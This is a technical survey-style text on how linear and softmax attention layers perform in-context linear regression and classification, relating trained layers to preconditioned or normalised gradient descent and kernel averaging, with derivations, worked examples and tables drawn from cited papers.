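Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. Every training step used new tasks, with weight vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and no label noise. They compared the trained layer with their hand-built layer, which takes one gradient step from zero. They chose the size of that step by searching for the lowest mean loss over 10,000 tasks.

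Least squares would make no error on these prompts, while one gradient step, even with the best step size for these inputs (about 1.5), would leave about half of the squared error of a model that always answers 0. Because the two methods differ this much, a match with either one is informative.

Over five random seeds, the trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step and made almost exactly the same predictions on 10,000 new tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the two models' sensitivities, the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query input. Because the layer's prediction is linear in the query, its sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the prompt. This vector was nearly the same as the one from the gradient step.

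Two layers can make the same predictions with different weights, so von Oswald and colleagues also tested the weights themselves. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-chosen ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two originals. They then widened the range of inputs beyond that used in training, where a step size tuned for smaller inputs is too large. The trained layer's loss rose as steeply as that of gradient descent. Finally, they applied the trained layer several times in a row with damped updates. The loss fell as it does under repeated gradient steps, although the layer was trained to be applied only once.

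### Why one step is the best this layer can do

A short argument explains the match. A linear attention head multiplies a score by a value, and both are linear in the entries of a demonstration's token. Its output can therefore depend on the demonstrations only through averages of products of two entries, and there are three kinds:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2.$$

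Suppose that $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. Switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every label, of the correct answer and of $m$, but leaves $S$ and the mean squared label unchanged. Terms built from $S$ or the mean squared label alone cannot follow the correct answer when it changes sign, so they only add error. The best layer does without them and predicts

$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{query}}^\top A\, m$$

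for some matrix $A$. This is one step of gradient descent from zero with the gradient multiplied by $A$, or preconditioned gradient descent. Extra heads do not help, because the sum of their outputs has the same form.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that, for standard Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, every setting of the weights that minimises the expected training loss implements one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) allows Gaussian inputs with any covariance and gives a formula for the matrix $A$ at a global minimum.

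Mahankali and colleagues also show that the layer approximates ridge regression. Up to a constant, its training loss is the expected squared distance between the weight vector it fits and the one ridge regression would fit. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for these tasks, but it has to invert a matrix that changes with every prompt. A layer that can only average products cannot do that, and one gradient step is the closest it can get to the ridge solution.

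So the theorems are partly about the architecture. A single linear layer can implement so few algorithms that training does little more than set the matrix $A$.

### The learned preconditioner

Let the inputs be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, let $w$ be standard Gaussian, and leave out label noise. Then $m = Sw$, and the expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(x_{\text{query}}^\top (AS - I)\,w\big)^2\big] = \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Lambda\; \mathbb{E}\big[(AS - I)(AS - I)^\top\big]\Big).$$

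Setting the derivative with respect to $A$ to zero gives $A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \mathbb{E}[S]$. The mean of $S$ is $\Lambda$. The mean of $S^2$ is larger than $\Lambda^2$, because $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, and for Gaussian inputs it is

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \Lambda^2 + \frac{1}{N}\big(\Lambda^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,\Lambda\big) = \Lambda\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I.$$

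Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. The best matrix is therefore $A = \Gamma^{-1}$, which agrees with the formulas in Ahn et al. and Zhang et al.

This matrix makes two corrections. The mean $m$ is on average $\Lambda w$, so it exaggerates the coordinates of $w$ for high-variance inputs. With many demonstrations, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and removes the exaggeration. The $1/N$ terms also shrink the step when there are few demonstrations, most in low-variance directions. The table shows both effects for two inputs with variances 10 and 1.

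| Demonstrations $N$ | Diagonal of $\Gamma^{-1}$ | Average share of $w_1$ recovered | Average share of $w_2$ recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083, 0.455 | 83% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.098, 0.893 | 98% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 0.1, 1 | 100% | 100% |

Ahn and colleagues interpret the trace term as a regulariser, like the penalty in ridge regression, that grows when there are few demonstrations or the inputs vary widely. The covariance is not in the prompt; the layer stores $\Gamma^{-1}$ in its weights, so it has the wrong matrix if the inputs later come from a different distribution.

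### Shrinking a noisy mean

When $\Lambda = I$, the preconditioner is just a step size:

$$\Gamma^{-1} = \frac{N}{N + d + 1}\, I.$$

In ten dimensions the step size is 0.48 for 10 demonstrations and 0.90 for 100. With unlimited demonstrations it would be 1, since $m$ would then equal $w$.

The smaller step compensates for sampling error in $m$. Even when the labels are exact, each one mixes all $d$ coordinates of $w$, and over a short prompt the unwanted contributions do not cancel. Averaged over tasks, each coordinate of $m$ misses the true value with a variance of $(d+1)/N$, while the coordinate itself has a variance of 1. The standard remedy for a noisy measurement is to multiply it by the signal's share of the total variance, which is

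$$\frac{1}{1 + (d+1)/N} = \frac{N}{N+d+1}.$$

With ten demonstrations in ten dimensions, a full step without shrinkage has an expected squared error of 1.1, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0. The learned step, which includes shrinkage, has an error of 0.52. Shrinkage matters much less with 100 demonstrations, where it reduces the error only from 0.110 to 0.099.

Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ requires more shrinkage. Mahankali and colleagues write the step size as a ratio of two expectations, which evaluates to $N/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$. With $N = d = 10$, noise of variance 1 lowers the step size only from 0.48 to 0.45, because sampling error already contributes 11 to the denominator.

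Noise also affects how much accuracy the layer loses by averaging only once. With exact labels, ridge regression with a vanishing penalty has no error, while the layer's error is 0.52. When the noise variance is 10, equal to the variance of the signal in the labels, the layer's error in estimating $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is 0.68 and that of the best ridge regression is about 0.62, so a single shrunken mean is nearly as good as any method.

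### Whether training reaches the minimum

The layer multiplies its value matrix by its key and query matrices, which makes the loss non-convex, so training could get stuck before reaching the minimum. Ahn et al. and Mahankali et al. describe the minimum but do not prove that training reaches it. Zhang et al. prove this for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

In this setting, the prediction depends on only two parts of the weights, a number $u$ that multiplies the labels in the value vectors and a matrix $U$ that sits between the query input and the demonstration inputs, with $A = uU$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $U$ and the gradient for $U$ is proportional to $u$, so if both start at exactly zero, training never changes them.

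Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a special starting point. They set $u$ to a small number $\alpha$, and $U$ to $\alpha$ times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1. The norm of $U$ therefore starts equal to $u$, and it stays equal throughout training because gradient flow keeps $u^2 - \|U\|^2$ constant. The proof also requires $\alpha^2 \|\Gamma\| \sqrt{d} < 2$, where $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. For $N = d = 10$ and $\Lambda = I$, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.55. Under these conditions, $uU$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$.

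The trained layer has a fixed amount of shrinkage, suited to the $N$ demonstrations of its training prompts. If a test prompt has $M$ demonstrations, and $a = N/(N+d+1)$ is the learned step size, its relative error for $\Lambda = I$ is

$$\frac{a^2 (d+1)}{M} + (1-a)^2.$$

The first term is sampling error, which falls as $M$ grows. The second is a bias that only longer training prompts can reduce. The errors in ten dimensions are as follows.

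| Demonstrations at test time | Trained with 10 demonstrations | Trained with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.019 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 0.010 |

A layer trained on prompts with ten demonstrations still roughly halves its estimate of $w$ when given a thousand, even though the estimate is then precise. A layer trained on prompts with a hundred gives far too much weight to a mean of ten. Ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and covariance, Zhang and colleagues give the general error rate as $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $M$ is the number of demonstrations in the test prompt and $N$ is the number in each training prompt. Ridge regression does not have this lasting bias, because its penalty matters less as data accumulate. The layer has therefore learned an estimator for one prompt length, which does not adjust to the number of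 demonstrations in a new prompt.

### Later work on the assumptions

The convergence theorem assumes an unlimited supply of fresh tasks, with $w$ drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. It also merges the key and query matrices into one matrix and the value and output matrices into another. Most later work has relaxed one of these conditions at a time.

Real transformers learn their key and query matrices separately. If these are large enough, the layer can compute the same functions as before, but it may learn them along a different path. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the two versions and finds that they reach a similar diagonal solution when training data are plentiful, but that separate matrices eventually generalise better when data are scarce. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites evidence that the choice can markedly change the learning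 trajectory.

When the key and query matrices are separate, the optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies a layer with several heads, each with key and query weights of rank one. From small initial weights, gradient flow learns one head at a time, with a plateau before each. Spectral gradient flow, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser, avoids these plateaus. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also keeps the matrices separate, for tasks confined to low-dimensional subspaces. When the weights start as a small multiple of the identity, training leaves the layer's principal directions fixed and changes only how much each one is scaled.

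For merged matrices, *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) follows the whole course of training, not just its end point. Boursier and Boyer extend the convergence result to softmax attention with long prompts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyse training on a finite number of task vectors instead of an unlimited supply, so the layer may overfit those tasks.

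The layer can end up with the same procedure even when the labels are not linear. Mahankali and colleagues show, for example, that if a random neural network with Gaussian weights generates the labels, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. But the layer's prediction is always linear in the query input, which limits how well it can fit nonlinear labels. If the labels are $(w \cdot x)^2 - 1$, which do not change when $x$ becomes $-x$, the layer can do no better than answer 0, however many demonstrations it receives. For labels $(w \cdot x)^3$, with $w$ of length 1 and standard Gaussian inputs, the best linear prediction is $3\, w \cdot x$, which accounts for 60% of the variance. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) shows that linear attention can extract only the linear component of the labels, and other parts of the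 model must supply the rest.

### Tasks that share a non-zero mean

The result depends more than it may seem on the assumption that the tasks' weight vectors average to zero. If they are centred on some $\beta^* \neq 0$, then $w$ and $-w$ are no longer equally likely, and the argument for using $m$ alone fails. A sensible learner would then start from $\beta^*$ and use the demonstrations to correct it. The hand-built layer of von Oswald and colleagues can do this only if the query's label slot starts at $-\beta^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, but in the standard prompt it starts at zero.

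The layer cannot add the missing $\beta^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ by itself, because everything it adds is an average over the demonstrations. It can only approximate the term with something like $\beta^{*\top} S\, x_{\text{query}}$, which is correct on average when $\Lambda = I$ but varies from prompt to prompt.

The cost of this is the subject of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*. They compare linear attention with a linear transformer block, which adds a feed-forward layer without its nonlinearity. That layer can read the query input and add $\beta^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ directly. The best error of the block does not depend on $\beta^*$ at all, while the best error of a single attention head exceeds it by at least

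$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\; \beta^{*\top} \Lambda\, \beta^*.$$

For 20-dimensional inputs with $\Lambda = I$, 40 demonstrations and $\beta^* = (10, \dots, 10)$, this is 32.5. If the tasks vary around $\beta^*$ with variance 1 per coordinate, a fixed rule that ignores the demonstrations and answers $\beta^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ has an error of 20. Linear attention alone therefore does worse than this rule. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett call the gap irreducible because no choice of weights removes it, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as prompts get longer.

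The best linear transformer block takes one preconditioned gradient step from $\beta^*$. Without label noise, and with unit variance around $\beta^*$, its preconditioner is the same $\Gamma^{-1}$ as before. If the noise is at least comparable to the signal, the block's excess error is within a constant factor of the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Whether training finds this solution is less settled than in the zero-mean case. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove convergence for a model whose parameters are the starting vector and the preconditioner, but leave the training of the full block as an open question.

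They also trained six-layer GPT-2-style models in the same setting, with and without feed-forward layers.

| Mean of the tasks | Loss with feed-forward layers | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, \dots, 0)$ | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| $(10, \dots, 10)$ | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The theorem does not cover these deeper softmax models, but they behave as one would expect from it. Without feed-forward layers, they do well only when the tasks are centred on zero.

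Adding heads can partly substitute for starting from the prior mean. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, prove that a linear layer gains nothing from more than $d + 1$ heads. In their experiments with ten dimensions and ten demonstrations, the error fell as they added heads up to eleven and then levelled off. The error stayed above that of one gradient step from the prior mean, and the gap grew in proportion to $\|\beta^*\|^2$.

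One way heads can help is by pooling their averages. Together, $d$ heads can compute $\frac{1}{dN}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2$ and multiply it by $\beta^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. For standard Gaussian inputs, this average has mean 1 and variance $2/(dN)$, so it can stand in for the constant 1. With $d = N = 10$, it is typically off by about 14%. The resulting error grows with $\|\beta^*\|^2$, as in the experiments.

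Xie and colleagues close the gap by adding a trainable vector $v$ and writing $v \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ into the query's label slot as an initial guess. A single trained head then matched one gradient step from the prior mean in both loss and predictions. They do not prove that this solution is the global minimum.

Another of their theorems is wrong as stated. They claim that with unlimited demonstrations and a non-zero prior mean, the gradient of linear attention's loss is never zero. But with unlimited demonstrations and $\Lambda = I$, the mean $m$ equals $w$ exactly, so a head that outputs $m \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ makes no error and the gradient there is zero. The proof treats the labels in a prompt as independent, although they all depend on the same $w$. The gap they measured with ten demonstrations is real, but it comes from the prompts being short, which is consistent with the $1/N$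 rate of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett.

Xie and colleagues also tried initial guesses with two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that rated how similar two sentences are. A small separate model supplied a guess for each demonstration and for the query, and the language models' errors fell. The guesses add information from another model, so they could help whether or not a language model takes gradient steps.

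## Does softmax attention average in the same way?

The exact results in the last section are for linear attention, whereas standard transformers use softmax. A softmax head cannot directly copy the linear construction, but it can take almost the same gradient step if its scores are small and a second head cancels an unwanted term. With larger scores, it instead averages mainly over a few high-scoring demonstrations.

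### A ratio of two means

Take a softmax head that attends from the query to the $N$ demonstrations. Let its query vector be $\omega x_{\text{query}}$, its keys the inputs $x_i$, and its values the labels multiplied by a number $\mu$. (The number $\omega$ absorbs the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$.) The head outputs

$$\hat{y} = \mu\; \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \exp(\omega\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})\; y_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \exp(\omega\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})},$$

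which is one sample mean divided by another. At $\omega = 0$ every exponential is 1, and this is the uniform head that averages the labels.

The score is also a measure of distance, because

$$x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x_i\|^2 + \|x_{\text{query}}\|^2 - \|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2\big).$$

The query's length cancels in the ratio. If all demonstration inputs have the same length and $\omega$ is positive, the weight of a demonstration is proportional to $\exp(-\omega\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2/2)$, a Gaussian kernel. The head then computes a kernel-weighted average of the labels, which statisticians call a Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

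This reading fails when inputs differ in length, because longer inputs get extra weight. The running example has demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 5)$. For a query of 2 and $\omega = 1$, the head puts 87% of its weight on the input 3 and only 12% on the input 2, which matches the query exactly.

### What small scores give

For a score $s$ close to zero, $e^s \approx 1 + s$. Let $s_i$ be the scores, $v_i$ the values, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{v}$ their means. The numerator of the ratio is then about $\bar{v} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i v_i$ and the denominator about $1 + \bar{s}$. Since $1/(1+\bar{s}) \approx 1 - \bar{s}$, dropping all products of two scores leaves

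$$\text{output} \;\approx\; \bar{v} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - \bar{s})\, v_i.$$

The second term is the sample covariance between scores and values. For the head above with $\mu = 1$, the expansion becomes

$$\hat{y} \;\approx\; \bar{y} + \omega\; x_{\text{query}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}).$$

The sum is the mean of label times input that drives the first gradient step, except that it uses centred inputs, $x_i - \bar{x}$.

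In the running example, the mean label is 4 and the covariance between input and label is 1, so the expansion predicts $4 + 4\omega$ for a query of 4.

| $\omega$ | Attention weights | Output of the head | Small-score expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.320, 0.333, 0.347 | 4.040 | 4.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.212, 0.316, 0.472 | 4.364 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.000, 0.018, 0.982 | 4.999 | 8 |

At $\omega = 1$ the expansion fails completely, because no weighted average of 2, 5 and 5 can exceed 5. Least squares predicts 7.7 for this query, and a single head can reach that value only by multiplying its average by a larger $\mu$.

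### Two heads cancel the mean

In the standard regression experiment, inputs and tasks are centred on zero, so the mean label has an expected value of zero and contributes only noise. A head with a small $\omega$ needs a large $\mu$ to bring its gradient term up to a useful size, and the large $\mu$ also magnifies this noise.

A second head with $-\omega$ and $-\mu$ removes the problem. Its mean-label term is $-\mu\bar{y}$, which cancels the first head's, while the two gradient terms add up:

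$$\hat{y} \;\approx\; 2\mu\omega\; x_{\text{query}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}).$$

This is one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size $2\mu\omega$, on the squared error with centred inputs. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) call it debiased gradient descent in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They prove that if $2\mu\omega$ stays fixed, the gap between the two heads and the gradient step shrinks at least in proportion to $\omega$, up to logarithmic factors.

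With $\omega = 0.01$ and $\mu = 50$, the two heads in the example compute averages of 4.0397 and 3.9597. Multiplying the difference by 50 gives 4.00, which is the prediction from a centred step of size 1. An uncentred step of the same size would give 36. The predictions differ so much because the inputs here average 2. When the inputs average about zero, as in most experiments, the two predictions are nearly equal.

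### Positive and negative heads in trained models

He and colleagues found this arrangement in models that started from ordinary random weights. They trained one softmax layer with one to four heads on prompts of 40 demonstrations, with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance 0.1, and weight vectors whose squared length averaged 1. They trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each.

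In every trained head, the score depended only on $\omega\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and the value only on the label, so two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$, describe each head. A lone head had $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. With two heads, one had $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other had the same numbers negated. In one four-head model, two negative heads together balanced a single positive head, and the fourth head had both numbers near zero and did nothing. He and colleagues report the same limiting values, 0.13 and 3.5, for every model with at least two heads.

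The values fit the theory closely. The learned step size is $2 \times 0.1267 \times 3.5006 = 0.887$. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, He and colleagues derive an optimum of

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,d/N} = 0.879.$$

Their approximation to the training loss explains why a second head helps. For a single head, the expected squared error, leaving out label noise, is roughly

$$(1 - \mu\omega)^2 + \mu^2\,\frac{(1+\sigma^2)\,e^{d\omega^2}}{N}.$$

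The first term is the error from a slope of the wrong size, and the second is sampling error. The factor $e^{d\omega^2}$ never falls below 1, so some sampling error remains even when $\omega$ is near zero and the head outputs a noisy mean label. The best compromise is $\omega = 1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.45$, where the error is 0.27, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

For a pair of opposite heads, the error becomes

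$$(1 - 2\mu\omega)^2 + 4\mu^2\,\frac{(1+\sigma^2)\sinh(d\omega^2)}{N}.$$

Here $\sinh(d\omega^2)$ does go to zero with $\omega$, and the smallest possible error is 0.12. In the experiments, too, all the multi-head models did better than the single head, and their error curves matched that of one gradient step. The formula is almost flat for small $\omega$, so shrinking $\omega$ below its learned value of 0.127 would lower the error by at most 0.0001.

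He and colleagues describe the multi-head predictor as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. That factor applies to the total error, which includes 0.1 from label noise under any method. Beyond this noise, one centred gradient step leaves an error of 0.14 by exact calculation, slightly more than the approximation gives, while the best ridge regression leaves about 0.015. The trained layer is therefore close to the best single step, but its error beyond label noise is still about ten times that of ridge regression.

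The exponential does not matter much. When He and colleagues replaced it with $1 + \tanh(s)$, $1 + Cs$ or $(1 + Cs)^2$ and kept the normalisation, two-head models again formed opposite pairs, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. With correlated inputs, the scores used a matrix close to the preconditioner that linear attention learns, although He and colleagues only conjecture that the two are the same. When each input had two labels but the layer had three heads, one head was the positive head for one label and the negative head for the other.

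### Prompts longer than those in training

He and colleagues also trained their models on 40 demonstrations and tested them on 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling as the prompts grew, while the error of linear attention started to rise beyond 40 demonstrations.

This happens because their linear layer always divides by 40, so with 100 demonstrations its output is 2.5 times too large. A softmax head divides by the sum of the exponentials of its scores, which is close to the number of demonstrations when the scores are near zero. The table gives the expected error of one gradient step, without label noise, using the step size that is best for 40 demonstrations.

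| Demonstrations at test time | Divisor stays at 40 | Divisor matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the errors for a pair of softmax heads with small scores. Linear attention has the same errors if its divisor is reset for each prompt, so the comparison shows the benefit of normalising the weights rather than of softmax itself. The softmax pair also does not adjust the amount of shrinkage, but keeps the step size that suited its training prompts, as the linear layers in the last section do.

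### Gaussian tokens make the linear formula exact

With Gaussian tokens and an infinitely long prompt, the small-score expansion holds for scores of any size. Boursier and Boyer base their analysis of softmax on this. Let the tokens have mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$ (both letters are redefined here), and let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the query, key and value matrices. The attention score from a token $z$ to another token $u$ is $b \cdot u$, where $b = K^\top Q z$.

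Softmax multiplies the density of the tokens by $e^{b \cdot u}$ and rescales the result. For a Gaussian density, the exponent becomes

$$b \cdot u - \tfrac{1}{2}(u - m)^\top \Gamma^{-1} (u - m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u - m - \Gamma b)^\top \Gamma^{-1}(u - m - \Gamma b) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels in the ratio. What remains is a Gaussian with the same covariance and its centre moved from $m$ to $m + \Gamma b$, so the average value vector is

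$$V(m + \Gamma b) = Vm + V\Gamma K^\top Q z.$$

The first term is the mean value, and the second is the covariance between values and scores, as in the small-score expansion. For example, if the tokens are standard normal numbers and the score is $2u$, the head returns 2.

In noise-free linear regression with inputs of mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a demonstration $(x, w \cdot x)$ is a Gaussian token with mean zero, and the covariance between input and label is $\Sigma w$. A head with scores $x_i \cdot U x_{\text{query}}$ and values $\mu y_i$ therefore outputs

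$$\mu\, w^\top \Sigma\, U x_{\text{query}}.$$

If $\mu U = \Sigma^{-1}$, this is the correct answer, $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. One head is enough in this limit, because the mean label of an infinitely long prompt is exactly zero.

Boursier and Boyer show that training on long prompts can find this solution. They bound how much the head's output and gradients differ between finite and infinite prompts, so training on long prompts stays close to the much simpler infinite case over any fixed stretch of time. If training begins from the same kind of special starting point as in the convergence proof for linear attention, the softmax head's error falls below any chosen level for long enough prompts, though the theorem doesn't give the required prompt length.

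In experiments, they compared a single softmax head with a linear one that divides by the prompt length, training and testing each pair at the same length. The linear head had the lower error at every length, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. This is consistent with He and colleagues' results, where the linear layer did worse only because its divisor was fixed. A single softmax head has extra sampling error from the mean label.

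### How slowly a finite prompt approaches the limit

Boursier and Boyer's bound on the mean squared gap, given earlier, shrinks roughly as a power of $N$, and that power can be very small. For one fixed query token $z$ and prompt tokens of spread $\sigma$, their bound does fall as $1/N$, but with a factor of

$$\exp\!\big(4\sigma^2 \|Uz\|^2\big), \qquad U = K^\top Q.$$

The factor is 55 when $\sigma\|Uz\| = 1$ and almost nine million when it is 2.

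Because of this large factor, the bound averaged over queries shrinks more slowly as the prompt grows. Some queries have a large enough norm to make the bound useless, and longer prompts only gradually make them rarer. In one dimension with $U = \sigma = 1$ and a standard normal query, the factor exceeds $N$ whenever $|z| > \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln N}$. The probability of such a query shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes about 256 times as many tokens. These are upper bounds, and a particular head may converge much faster.

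Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, find a similar pattern. For query tokens within a distance $R$ of the origin, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with $R$. For averages over the output tokens, such as their mean, the factor grows only polynomially, but the error falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$. When the scores become so large that softmax approaches a hard maximum, they prove only logarithmic convergence. An error that falls as $1/\ln N$, for example, halves when $N$ goes from a thousand tokens to a million.

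### Large scores shrink the sample

A large score makes the average depend on few demonstrations. If $a_i$ are the attention weights, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Independent noise in the labels then has the same effect on the weighted average as on a plain mean of $N_{\text{eff}}$ labels. In the running example with a query of 4, the effective size is 3.0 at $\omega = 0.01$, 2.7 at $\omega = 0.1$ and 1.04 at $\omega = 1$.

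For Gaussian scores with standard deviation $s$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about $N e^{-s^2}$, as long as this is well above 1. With 1,000 demonstrations, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 368 at $s = 1$ and 18 at $s = 2$. At $s = 3$ the formula gives 0.12, which is impossible; the approximation fails because a handful of demonstrations hold nearly all the weight.

This also explains the factor $e^{d\omega^2}/N$ in He and colleagues' loss, which is one over the effective sample size because the scores have a variance of about $d\omega^2$. By this measure, their single trained head averages over about 10 of its 40 demonstrations, and each head in the opposite pair averages over about 37.

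The Gaussian limit is still correct for large scores, but few prompts are long enough to reach it. At $s = 3$, softmax has to average over tokens whose scores lie around three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one token in 740 scores higher than that. A prompt of 100 demonstrations will usually contain none, so the head returns something close to the value of its highest-scoring token. It then acts more like a nearest-neighbour rule than an average over the whole prompt. This suits functions that change from place to place, but it wastes data when the function is linear.

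### Weights equal to losses

Unequal weights can also serve a purpose. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct a softmax head that weights each demonstration by its loss. The labels are 1 or −1, and a linear classifier $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its loss on a demonstration is $\exp(-\theta \cdot y_i x_i)$, which is small when the classifier is right by a wide margin. (This is the exponential loss. Zhang and Cao follow a convention that counts it as logistic regression, but their result is not exact for the usual logistic loss.)

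The demonstration tokens hold the products $y_i x_i$, and one further token holds $\theta$. That token gives demonstration $i$ the score $-\theta \cdot y_i x_i$, so softmax exponentiates the score and gets precisely the loss. With values $\alpha y_i x_i$, the head outputs

$$\alpha\, \frac{\sum_i \exp(-\theta \cdot y_i x_i)\; y_i x_i}{\sum_i \exp(-\theta \cdot y_i x_i)} = -\alpha\, \frac{\nabla \hat{L}_N(\theta)}{\hat{L}_N(\theta)}.$$

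Adding this to $\theta$ is a step of gradient descent with the gradient divided by the empirical risk. Zhang and Cao call this normalised gradient descent. Each layer takes one exact step with one head, whereas Bai and colleagues needed many ReLU heads to approximate a gradient step for the logistic loss.

Suppose $\theta = (1, 0)$ and the prompt has three demonstrations.

| $y_i x_i$ | $\theta \cdot y_i x_i$ | Loss | Attention weight |
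|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The weighted mean of the first column is $(0.42, 1.58)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the new classifier is $(1.42, 1.58)$, which already points almost in the best direction, $(1, 1)$.

The head computes the empirical risk here only as its divisor, and the risk can't be recovered from the output, because making every loss ten times larger would leave the attention weights unchanged. Dividing by the risk keeps the gradient steps from shrinking as the losses approach zero, which they all do once the classifier separates the two classes. Over many layers, $\theta$ converges in direction to the classifier with the widest margin, with an error of order $\ln N/(\alpha L)$ after $L$ layers. As $\theta$ grows, so do the differences between the scores, and the weight moves to the demonstrations closest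 to the boundary.

Zhang and Cao also prove that training can produce such a layer. They train it to imitate one step of plain gradient descent from a random $\theta$ of length 1, on Gaussian inputs with variance $\tau^2$ per coordinate. The number of demonstrations must be at least on the order of $d^2$. The weights can start at zero, unlike those of linear attention, because a uniform softmax head already outputs a mean that training can improve. The trained layer takes normalised steps, even though it was trained to imitate a plain one, and its step size is about $e^{\tau^2/2}$ times that of the plain step.

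They take this as a sign that transformers are "not merely algorithm imitators". A simpler explanation is that a head of this form always divides by the sum of its weights, so it cannot take a plain step. At a random $\theta$ of length 1, the empirical risk is close to $e^{\tau^2/2}$ in nearly every prompt, and the learned step size multiplies that factor back in. The two algorithms behave differently only when the layer runs repeatedly and the risk falls.

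### Weights equal to similarities

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) interpret softmax classification differently in *Softmax > Linear*. In their account, the attention weights measure how similar each demonstration's input is to the query and do not depend on the losses.

They start from a classifier that gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$ and take one gradient step on the cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss for classes. The step is in the space of functions that a Gaussian kernel generates, so the result need not be linear in the input. At the starting point every demonstration has the same loss. The step therefore raises the score of class $c$ by

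$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

apart from a term that is equal for all classes and has no effect. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ the width of the kernel. If all inputs have length 1, a softmax head computes the same sum except that it divides by the total weight of all the demonstrations. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this divisor as part of the learning rate, which is then smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query.

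But an ordinary learning rate does not depend on the query, and the same formula is just a kernel-weighted vote on the label. Calling it a gradient step adds an interpretation without changing any prediction. Zhang and Cao's construction is more like an optimiser, because it carries a classifier from layer to layer and reweights the demonstrations as their losses change.

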